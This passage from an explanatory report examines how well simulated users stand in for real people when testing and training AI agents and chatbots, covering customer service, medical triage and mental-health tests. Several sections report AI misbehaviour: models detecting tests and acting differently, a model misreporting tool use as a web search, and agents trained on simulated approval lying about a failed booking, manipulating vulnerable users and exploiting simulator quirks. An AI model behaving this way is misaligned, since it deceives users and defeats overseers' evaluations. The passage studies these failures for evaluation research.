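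The human results also have weaknesses. The participants were playing a part, with no money or travel plans at stake. Real customers have more reason to notice a refund to the wrong card, but they may also be angrier or change their minds halfway through, so it is unclear whether agents would do better or worse with them. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard sessions with poor role-play. In a check of 51 sessions, the model rejected 9 of the 11 that a researcher considered bad and 6 of the 40 they considered good. If it tended to reject sessions with confused participants, the 63.6% is too high and the true gap is larger.

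The benchmark also has faulty tasks, as later audits found. Both kinds of customer faced the same tasks, which partly protects the comparison. A task that no one can pass lowers both success rates equally and hides part of the gap, but an ambiguous instruction might confuse people more than models, or the reverse. The definition of success is also open to dispute. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, though they may have overlooked some of the agent's mistakes.

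Another objection is that the index identifies most behaviours by matching words and patterns, so "please" counts as politeness even in an angry message. The reaction score also covers all of a customer's messages, including those that don't follow an error by the agent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked the style result with a separate program, which also rated the simulator as more formal than people. The index also compares averages, so a simulator that always plays the same mildly polite customer could match a population of very curt and very polite people. Simulations of pilots had the same weakness when they used an average compliance rate. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes comparing whole distributions instead, along eight dimensions that include length, emotion, knowledge and errors.

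### Simulators trained on human conversations

Language models make unrealistic customers, perhaps because developers train most of them to be helpful assistants. In *ChatBench* (2025), GPT-4o played people who answer test questions with an AI's help. It could not reproduce human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how well people and the AI do together. Further training on real conversations brought the simulated results closer to the human ones.

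Several groups have since trained simulators on much more data, partly because developers also want to train agents against them. Gul, Laban and colleagues released UserLM-2.0 in October and described it in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (2026). They first trained a model to predict what users wrote in real chatbot conversations, then rewarded it for conveying everything in its instruction, ending the conversation at the right time, and fooling a detector, a second model trained to tell real users from simulated ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because, with a fixed detector, the simulator learned a few tricks that fooled that detector and little else.

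Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if it had no basic faults, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the instruction, and passed as human on at least one of three detectors. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. GPT-5.6-Sol, a recent general-purpose model, managed 6.7% because its messages rarely passed as human. UserLM-2.0 did worse on complicated requests. When the instruction contained seven separate pieces of information, only 13% of its conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones. It was trained and tested only on conversations with chatbots, not with agents that change a database.

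Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to write replies that a judge cannot tell from a particular user's own. They showed people a user's earlier messages and two replies, one of them real. Participants chose the model's reply 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for Reddit discussions. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time, so a higher figure means the model's replies fit people's idea of a human reply better than the real ones do. The test also covers only single replies, and a simulated customer whose replies are each plausible can still give the agent too much help over a whole conversation.

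RealUserSim instead puts a profile of a real user in the simulator's prompt. According to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a language model writes these profiles from real conversations and includes demographic details, instructions on how to behave and sample messages. RealUserSim also comes with a test of how closely simulated users match real ones in persona, style, technical skill, flow of information and pacing. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a small simulator from October 2026 scored 94.0 on this test and Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6.

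None of these scores measures whether an agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. The results for OdysSim show why that needs a separate test. In *ODYSSIM* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained this small model on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public data sets and tested it on τ-bench without further training. Its reaction score was 93.2, close to the 93.5 for people and higher than any earlier simulator's. But its User-Sim Index was 75.4, slightly below DeepSeek-V3.1's, and its calibration error was 0.255. Of the 31 simulators in the earlier study, only GPT-3.5 Turbo had a larger error.

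## Simulated patients and users in safety tests of chatbots

A chatbot that gives health advice can miss an emergency. Developers often test such chatbots on simulated patients because real patients are slow to recruit and could be harmed. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the same test with people and with simulated patients. The simulated patients did far better, and their results hardly predicted which situations people would find difficult.

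### People who asked a chatbot for medical advice

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Participants chose a response and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later to simulated patients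 who consulted the same models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

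Some of the loss happened before the chatbot answered. The three models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues found that 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely began with incomplete information, and users added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two participants described the headache to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only one mentioned that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

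People were also barely able to pick out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people then put in their final answers, 39% were correct.

### The same scenarios with simulated patients

GPT-4o played all the simulated patients. Its prompt specified that it had no medical knowledge and should describe the symptoms in everyday language, without inventing any, and keep its messages reasonably short. It ran through each scenario ten times with each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations.

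A developer who relied on these runs would expect about 39% of patients to finish without naming a relevant condition, but more than 65% of real people did so.

The developer could still use the simulation to find the most dangerous scenarios if simulated and human success rates rose and fell together across scenarios. Bean and colleagues tested this by regressing the human success rate in each scenario on the simulated one. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between scenarios in the simulation corresponds to a 10-point difference among people. For choosing a response, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three chatbots. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not predict which scenarios people would struggle with. The slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, but none of the confidence intervals extends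 above 0.62.

The simulated patients were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten patients chose the best response or none did. If ten people each independently had a 43% chance of choosing it, this would happen only about 0.4% of the time. The 300 conversations therefore provide little more information than 30 would.

Bean and colleagues used only one prompt, so their experiment cannot separate the causes, but the set-up suggests several. The scenarios deliberately include irrelevant details, so people had to work out which symptoms mattered. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of medical text, and telling it that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove what it learned. It may therefore have mentioned the important symptoms and recognised the correct suggestion more often than a layperson would. Another possible cause is that one model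 stood in for 997 different people.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical consultations, compares simulated patients by how faithfully they answer from the patient's record. A good one gives the recorded facts, says "don't know" when the record has no answer, and denies any symptom that the record doesn't list. These rules make the test repeatable, but they favour a simulated patient who, unlike real patients, never forgets or misunderstands. The chatbot's diagnostic accuracy stayed between 29% and 31% whichever of three models played the patient. The three simulators therefore agree with one another, but they could all be making the same mistakes about people.

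### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three chatbots are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the chatbots in the study could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time. A newer model would help people more if it prompted them to say when a headache began, or made the most urgent possibility hard to overlook. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better scores on medical tests will lead to better results for real users.

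Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested newer models in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, but did not recruit patients. They were responding to Ramaswamy and colleagues, who had reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies in a test that made it choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave 17 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in this exam format and as messages a patient might write. They concluded that the format caused the failures.

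Testing a chatbot with exam questions also simulates a user, one who supplies a complete case and won't answer the chatbot's questions. This format can make a chatbot look worse than it is, whereas Bean and colleagues' simulated patients made chatbots look better than they are. Patient-style messages are more realistic, but they cannot show whether real patients would mention the same symptoms or follow the advice.

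### Simulated users in distress

Researchers can't ethically put people in a suicidal crisis to test a chatbot, so mental-health tests depend heavily on simulated users. The same restriction makes it hard to check whether those simulated users behave like real people in crisis.

Researchers often check whether the simulator follows its instructions. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology read single messages and judged how distressed or deluded the writer seemed, and the team compared these ratings with what the simulator was supposed to express. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a similar check of VERA-MH, an open-source test in which language models play users at four levels of suicide risk. Clinicians' ratings matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and nearly all the rest were one level off. If a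 test scores the chatbot against the intended level, and the simulated user sounds even slightly less at risk than intended, a reasonable answer can count as a failure.

Clinicians can also judge whether simulated users seem real. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians rated the simulated users' communication style "somewhat realistic", with a median of 3 out of 5. In *SimAI* (2026), thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulator for 15 minutes and rated its authenticity 4.60 out of 5 on average. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on teenagers' mental-health conversations, four clinicians compared ten conversations, and the researchers then chose GPT-5.6 Terra to play the teenagers.

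*VERA-MH* (2026) points out that the clinicians giving these ratings may be comparing the simulated users with people in therapy, who talk differently from people using a chatbot. A simulator could therefore earn a high rating by talking like a therapy patient rather than a chatbot user.

Comparing simulated conversations with human ones is more informative. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) did this for depression, using seven language models in two simulation frameworks.

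| | Human conversations | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Repetitive accounts of the problem, with little reflection | Over 40% of patients throughout the first 16 turns | A quick shift away by about turn 3 |
| Emotionally neutral messages | Roughly 30% to 50% at any turn | Hardly any after the first turn |

The simulated patients also became positive by about the fourth turn. In a safety test, a chatbot would get credit for this recovery even if its advice did not cause it, and the test would seldom include a long conversation with someone who does not improve. However, the comparison was designed for simulators that train counsellors, and it used crowdsourced and acted human conversations because real therapy records are private. A language model also played the therapist for the simulated patients, which may account for part of the difference.

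*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compares simulated users with real ones, using 1,000 real chatbot conversations on 16 subjects, including 62 about mental health. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2, playing the user, wrote an average of 659 when its prompt described it only as a human user and 2,102 when the prompt gave it a persona suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. For all three general-purpose models in the study, tailored personas also made simulated users' personal details less like those that real users revealed. Tests that simulate vulnerable users tend to rely on detailed profiles, so they may be especially prone to this error.

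### What real conversations add

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company where several of them work. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, in which black meant "intensely thinking of it". Ash's separate safety classifier missed these messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis contacts. A researcher writing test messages is unlikely to think of such a code.

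Clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 conversations that the classifier had missed, and Ash had provided crisis contacts in 77 of them. In a separate check of 600 randomly chosen conversations, clinicians found six with such content, and Ash had provided crisis contacts in all six. The researchers calculated that misses affect at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the conversations in this sample involved any risk, so Ash could miss half of those and still be within the limit. Researchers can include as many at-risk users as they need in a simulated test, whereas few appear in real conversations.

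Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the two advantages in *DIAL*, a paper from the same company. They trained a simulated user to fool a detector of simulated users, then compared how often a mental-health system failed with the simulated user and with real users. They report a strong correlation between the two failure rates. This is better evidence for a safety claim than a realism rating, although a strong correlation doesn't show that the rates match.

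### Audits in which a model plays the user

In an automated audit, one language model plays the user over many turns, the tested chatbot replies, and another model scores the conversation for harm. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes such an audit of nine chatbots, run with a tool called Petri. Each simulated user combines one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, with an intention. The researchers describe these users as approximations that were designed to stress the chatbots and have not been calibrated against real patients.

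A chatbot's harmful reply to a plausible message is a real fault, whether a person or a simulator wrote the message. But the share of audits that end in harm depends on which users the auditor invents and how hard those users push the chatbot.

### When the model recognises a test

The errors described so far come from the simulated user misrepresenting people, while the tested system stays the same. A language model being tested can also detect signs that the user isn't real and behave differently because of them. These signs may have nothing to do with health, such as the absence of typing errors. Replacing the real person R with the human model H then also changes how the machine S behaves.

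Suppose a chatbot misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of test conversations and 5% of real ones as tests, it will misbehave in 0.01% of test conversations and in 0.95% of real ones, which is 95 times the rate in tests.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are. They showed records of GPT-5.2's interactions to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from each of six groups of traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

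These figures measure how well a model can detect a test when asked, and it may not do so unprompted. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. The tests behind these figures were also mainly exam questions, coding tasks and situations that tempt a model to misbehave, so they don't show how easily a model would recognise a simulated patient.

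### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method for making tests less recognisable is to reuse messages from real people. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes the procedure:

1. Researchers sample recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and software removes identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
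3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. A grading model checks the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, and an automated audit looks for new ones.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The copy of GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

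Replay correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 99.8%), while OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts was correct in 54%. The 13 cases include only disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. When Williams and colleagues included other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user, Replay's accuracy was 84%.

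The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a web search. Replay predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

A forecaster could also assume that each rate will stay the same between models. For GPT-5.4, replay's forecast was closer to the actual rate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and Williams and colleagues' preregistered test showed no overall advantage for replay. Replay did better in the categories that a developer most needs to know about before a release, those whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It was closer in eight of those 11 categories.

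Williams and colleagues also estimated how much error came from using people who had been talking to an older model. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations recorded with GPT-5.2 and others recorded with GPT-5.4 itself, and compared the results. Differences between the conversations caused less error than technical differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those technical differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

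Replay is not suited to very rare failures. OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The same grader also scores both the forecasts and the later measurements, so any kind of misbehaviour it overlooks would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

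### What the recorded person would have said next

A recorded conversation with an old model doesn't show how the user would respond to a new one. Suppose someone told the old model about a headache, received a list of possible causes, and thanked it. If the new model asks when the headache began, the recording contains no answer. Researchers can grade the question, but to continue the conversation they need a simulated user, whose answer may be more complete or more cooperative than a real person's.

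The replay therefore stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other, though their preliminary experiments with several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. That result applies to misbehaviour that a grader can see in a single reply, and is weak evidence about harms that build up over a long conversation, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot.

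For medical advice, replay would capture part of the problem that Bean and colleagues found. The recorded messages would leave out what real patients leave out, so a grader could see whether the new model noticed what was missing. But the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition to most of the people in that study, and many of them still left it out of their final answer. A recording doesn't show what those people would have done with the new model's advice.

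The recordings also reflect what people asked of the old model. A more capable model may attract new kinds of requests, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results with successive GPT-5 models do not show that replay would work after such a change.

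## Training AI agents against simulated users

The tests described so far use simulated users to evaluate existing systems. Developers also use simulated users to train agents. An error in the simulated user makes a test score wrong, but during training it can change how the agent behaves.

### The training loop

Developers usually train with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. One round goes as follows:

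1. The simulated user receives a goal, such as changing a flight, and talks with the agent until the conversation ends, much as in τ-bench.
2. A program computes the reward, by checking the outcome or by having another language model grade the conversation.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it behaves more as it did in the high-reward conversations.

A common algorithm for the last step, Group Relative Policy Optimization, runs several conversations from the same starting point and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose five conversations earn 6, 6, 6, 7 and 10 points. The average is 7, so the algorithm makes the agent's replies in the last conversation more likely and those in the first three less likely. It makes the same adjustment whether the agent earned the 10 by solving the user's problem or by using a phrase that happens to make this simulator reveal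 its information early.

### Why optimisation enlarges the simulator's errors

Suppose a developer has N agents that are all equally good with real people. The simulator scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The agent with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, the simulator overrates it by 5 × m points, where m is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

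| Agents compared | Average overrating of the best scorer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points |

The simulator is as accurate about each agent in the last row as in the first. Running more simulated conversations per agent would not reduce its errors, because they come from misspecification, not chance. Testing the winner with people would give an unbiased result, as long as people played no part in choosing it. If the developer instead tested 10 agents with 100 people each and picked the best, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of 5 points, and the winner's success rate would again be overestimated by about 8 points, but testing each agent with more people would reduce that error.

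Real agents also differ in quality, so selection does some good. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best scorer of 1,000 will score about 23 points above average, and half of that lead will reflect true quality.

In that example, a wider search always finds a better agent, but this stops being true if some behaviour raises an agent's score on the simulator while making it worse with people. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has a trick that adds 40 points on the simulator and loses 10 points with people. A search through 10 agents has a 1% chance of including such an agent, a search through 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a search through 10,000 will almost certainly include one and choose it. Reinforcement learning searches in a similar way, though it tries an enormous number of replies and keeps the ones that score well instead of comparing finished agents.

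### From dialogue systems to Overcooked

Researchers were already training spoken dialogue systems against statistical models of users in the early 2000s. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues complained that researchers rarely tried the resulting strategies on actual users. They proposed training systems on different simulators and then testing each system on every simulator. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) reports that they found a strategy learned with a good user model still worked with poor ones. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) called the gap between simulators and humans the major limitation of this kind of training.

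Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, pointed out that scores on different simulators are hard to compare. A system trained and tested on a difficult simulator tends to score lower than one trained and tested on an easy one, but it may do better with people because it was trained on harder situations.

An agent can also train with copies of itself, in effect using itself as the human model. This has worked very well in competitive games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) explains why it may fail in cooperative ones. An agent that expects perfect play benefits if its opponent makes a mistake, but can do badly if its partner makes one. For example, it may choose a move worth 8 points if its partner does the right thing and 1 point if not.

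They tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve onion soup. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in half. They trained a model to imitate human play on each half, using the first model as a training partner and the second as a test partner.

Agents trained with themselves did very well together but much worse with the test partner. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited there while their partner filled the bottom one. Agents trained with the human model, which imitated people, did much better with the test partner. When sixty people then played with the agents, the one trained with the human model beat the others in three kitchens and was about level with the best of them in the other two.

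The agent trained with an imitation of people had a smaller advantage over self-trained agents when working with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-trained agents' habits, which the imitation could not do. If so, the simulation made the self-trained agents look worse than they were.

In the same study, the researchers built a planner that relied completely on a human model to compute nearly the best possible actions for a given partner. It did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when it planned for one imitation and played with the other, even though both imitations came from the same set of recorded games. Carroll and colleagues also warned that an imitation becomes unreliable in situations that the recordings don't cover, and that reinforcement learning will exploit this.

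Later work tried training with a wider variety of partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test with 25 people, in which an agent trained with partners who followed different conventions scored higher in one kitchen than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). But this training prepares an agent only for the kinds of differences found among its training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wanted to cook only tomato soup. The agent, which had trained with many partners who were all trying to maximise the game's score, ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

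### Training on simulated approval

In the examples so far, agents that exploited the simulator learned something useless with people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied simulated users with weaknesses that some real people may share. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models.

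In one setting, the agent tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The simulated user could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told of an error. After training, the agent often claimed that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful wishes, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for supporting those wishes, which it began to do within a few rounds.

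The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else good advice. A simplified calculation shows why training can lead to this. Suppose vulnerable users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for good advice, and other users do the opposite.

| What the chatbot does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
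| Gives everyone good advice | 0.96 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 1.00 |

Targeting vulnerable users adds only 0.04 to the average, but it is the only way to reach the maximum. It is also hard to detect. A test with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including no vulnerable ones, and the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity hardly changed.

Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting it led the agent to stop lying and instead talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

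The experiments involved no real users because repeatedly deploying such models would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiments cannot show how many real people would react this way, though they do show that a small minority would be enough. As related evidence, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers.

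### A reward that rises while performance falls

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes training customer-service agents on 20,000 generated tasks. The team, from Baidu and Tsinghua University, computed the reward from the final state of a database, so an agent could not earn it with a conversation that only sounded successful. But the agent could still learn how to get extra help from one particular simulated customer.

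To look for this, they trained two versions of an agent based on Qwen-32B, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. One version used a temperature of 0.1, which makes a language model's replies very predictable, and the other used 1.0, which makes them more varied. They then tested both agents on τ²-bench, an extended version of τ-bench, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer.

| | Predictable customer in training | Varied customer in training |
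|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Higher, and rose faster | Lower |
| Shop tasks, tested with GPT-4.1 | Peaked around step 600 to 700, then fell sharply | Stable or improving, and eventually higher |

When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the test as well, the first agent's scores stayed high throughout, so a developer who tested only with the training simulator would have seen no problem. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agent had adapted to DeepSeek's habits, for instance by phrasing questions in ways that drew out hints. The scores fit this explanation, but they don't show which habits the agent exploited.

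This finding also bears on the main result in *LOGIGEN*. Its best agent succeeded in 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and that test, so some of the 38.8-point gain may depend on that customer, although the team used the higher temperature, which should have limited the problem. *LOGIGEN* also compares its agent with GPT-5, which scored 80.0%, but in tests with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

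### Two training partners, compared with 283 people

In May 2026, Suh, Raj and colleagues released *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, which tested whether people notice the difference between assistants trained with different simulators. They trained several copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same reward, grading models and algorithm, and changed only the simulated user. Each run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

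One simulated user was a language model instructed to role-play a person, which is the usual method. Another was the same model after further training on what people had written in about 270,000 real chatbot conversations. In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person took at least five turns, and at every turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one.

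| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with user trained on real messages | Preferred by people over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with user trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the original (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The two trained assistants also scored about the same with the role-playing user, at 88.5 and 88.7, but people preferred the second in 57.3% of direct comparisons.

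Suh and colleagues suggest that testing an assistant with simulators that were not used in its training can be a practical substitute for testing it with people. Their results support this for ranking the two trained assistants, since the second also did better with the simulator trained on real messages. The results give less support for using such tests to estimate the size of an improvement. The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 12 points with a simulator not used in its training, but people noticed no difference. It may have learned to produce responses that score well with the models that graded the conversations, which also stand in for people and were the same in training and in this test. The human study also covered only writing, while the simulated conversations covered many subjects.

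The team tried to improve the role-playing user by starting with a real person's first message and adding personas, such as an impatient user. They compared the resulting assistants on WildBench, in which an assistant writes the next reply in 1,024 real conversations and other language models grade it. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the original in 55.4% of conversations. Using real first messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding personas as well raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the user based on real messages won 68.4%. Using a larger model for that user raised the figure to 75.0%, but a larger and newer role-playing model brought no significant gain. No people tested these variants.

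An advantage of 58 choices to 42 is modest, and the assistant was small by current standards. But people judged the trained assistants in this study, and other evidence also suggests that training with simulated users can help real ones. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that tests with people confirmed the gains of UserRL, a 2025 framework for training agents with language models as users.

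### Transfer to nine other simulators

*MIMESIS*, from October 2026, goes further in training the simulator itself. The researchers trained its simulated user on human conversations, on people's own reports of why they wrote each message, and through practice in 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as refusing to clarify a request or gradually changing it. They then froze this simulator and trained an agent against it. For comparison, they trained another agent the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user.

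They tested both agents in eight environments with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1 and the one trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. A further method raised the average to 31.1. After each reply, another model reads the simulated user's private thoughts and reaction and writes a short coaching note, and training then favours the parts of the reply that fit the note.

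Nine out of nine is good evidence that the agent did not merely adapt to one simulator, but it is weaker evidence about people, because all nine simulators are language models and may share errors. For example, if they all give up information too readily, an agent that never learns to ask for it will still do well with each of them. The researchers did not test the trained agents with people.

### Remedies tested with people

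The remedies differ more in how researchers have tested them than in how promising they sound:

| Remedy | Tested with people? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train with an imitation of human players (Carroll and colleagues) | Yes, 60 | Better in three of five kitchens |
| Train with partners who follow different conventions (*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*) | Yes, 25 | Better than an expert human partner in one kitchen |
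| Train the simulator on real users' messages (Suh and colleagues) | Yes, 283 | Preferred over the original in 58.1% of choices |
| Add personas or real first messages (Suh and colleagues) | No | Better on WildBench |
| Make the simulator's replies more varied (Zeng and colleagues) | No | No decline with one other simulator |
| Train the simulator on realistic behaviours, and add coaching (*MIMESIS*) | No | Better with nine other simulators |
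| Add safety data or remove harmful conversations (Williams and colleagues) | No | Partial, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation |

The first and third remedies use recordings of what people did, and the second uses deliberately varied partners. The three human studies measured soup deliveries and preferences between drafts, not safety, so they don't show whether a more realistic simulator also prevents the manipulation that Williams and colleagues found.

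Other proposals would keep the simulator accurate while the agent changes. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) treats the simulator as a second model to train, to reduce the sim-to-real gap. Suh and colleagues suggest simulating only a few turns at a time, starting from points in real conversations, so that errors have less time to build up. But the agent may then never learn that asking a clarifying question early can help later. They also suggest collecting new conversations between people and the updated agent and retraining the simulator on them, which brings back some of the data collection that simulation was meant to avoid.

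A test with people applies only to the version of the agent they used. As Zhou and colleagues put it, success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator, and further training can make the agent more dependent on it. The first *LOGIGEN* agent performed best with GPT-4.1 around steps 600 to 700, so a good result with people at that point would not have revealed the decline that followed.

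## Checking a human model against people and correcting its errors

Developers cannot repeat tests with people after every change to a system, so they usually run a few and use the results to decide how far to trust the simulation. How strongly these tests support a safety claim depends on what the developers compare.

### What to compare

| Comparison | Typical check | What a good result can hide |
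|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Judges try to tell simulated behaviour from real behaviour | Plausible actions that real people seldom take |
| Single steps | The model predicts a person's next action | Small errors that add up, or that fall on the one action that matters |
| Outcomes | The system succeeds equally often with both | Errors that cancel in the average |
| Safety conclusion | Both lead to the same verdict on the system | A different verdict on the next system |

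The lower rows are closer to what a safety claim states, but passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the next.

Many researchers ask only whether simulated people seem believable. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, checked them click by click against 31,865 shopping sessions on Amazon. A language model received the page a shopper saw and the shopper's previous actions, and had to produce the next one. The best model given only a prompt got 11.86% of actions right. A much smaller model trained on real sessions got 17.26%. The test is strict, since a page of search results offers many links and the same shopper might click a different one tomorrow. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the simulation would mislead a developer, but it does show that simulated shoppers can seem believable and still be inaccurate.

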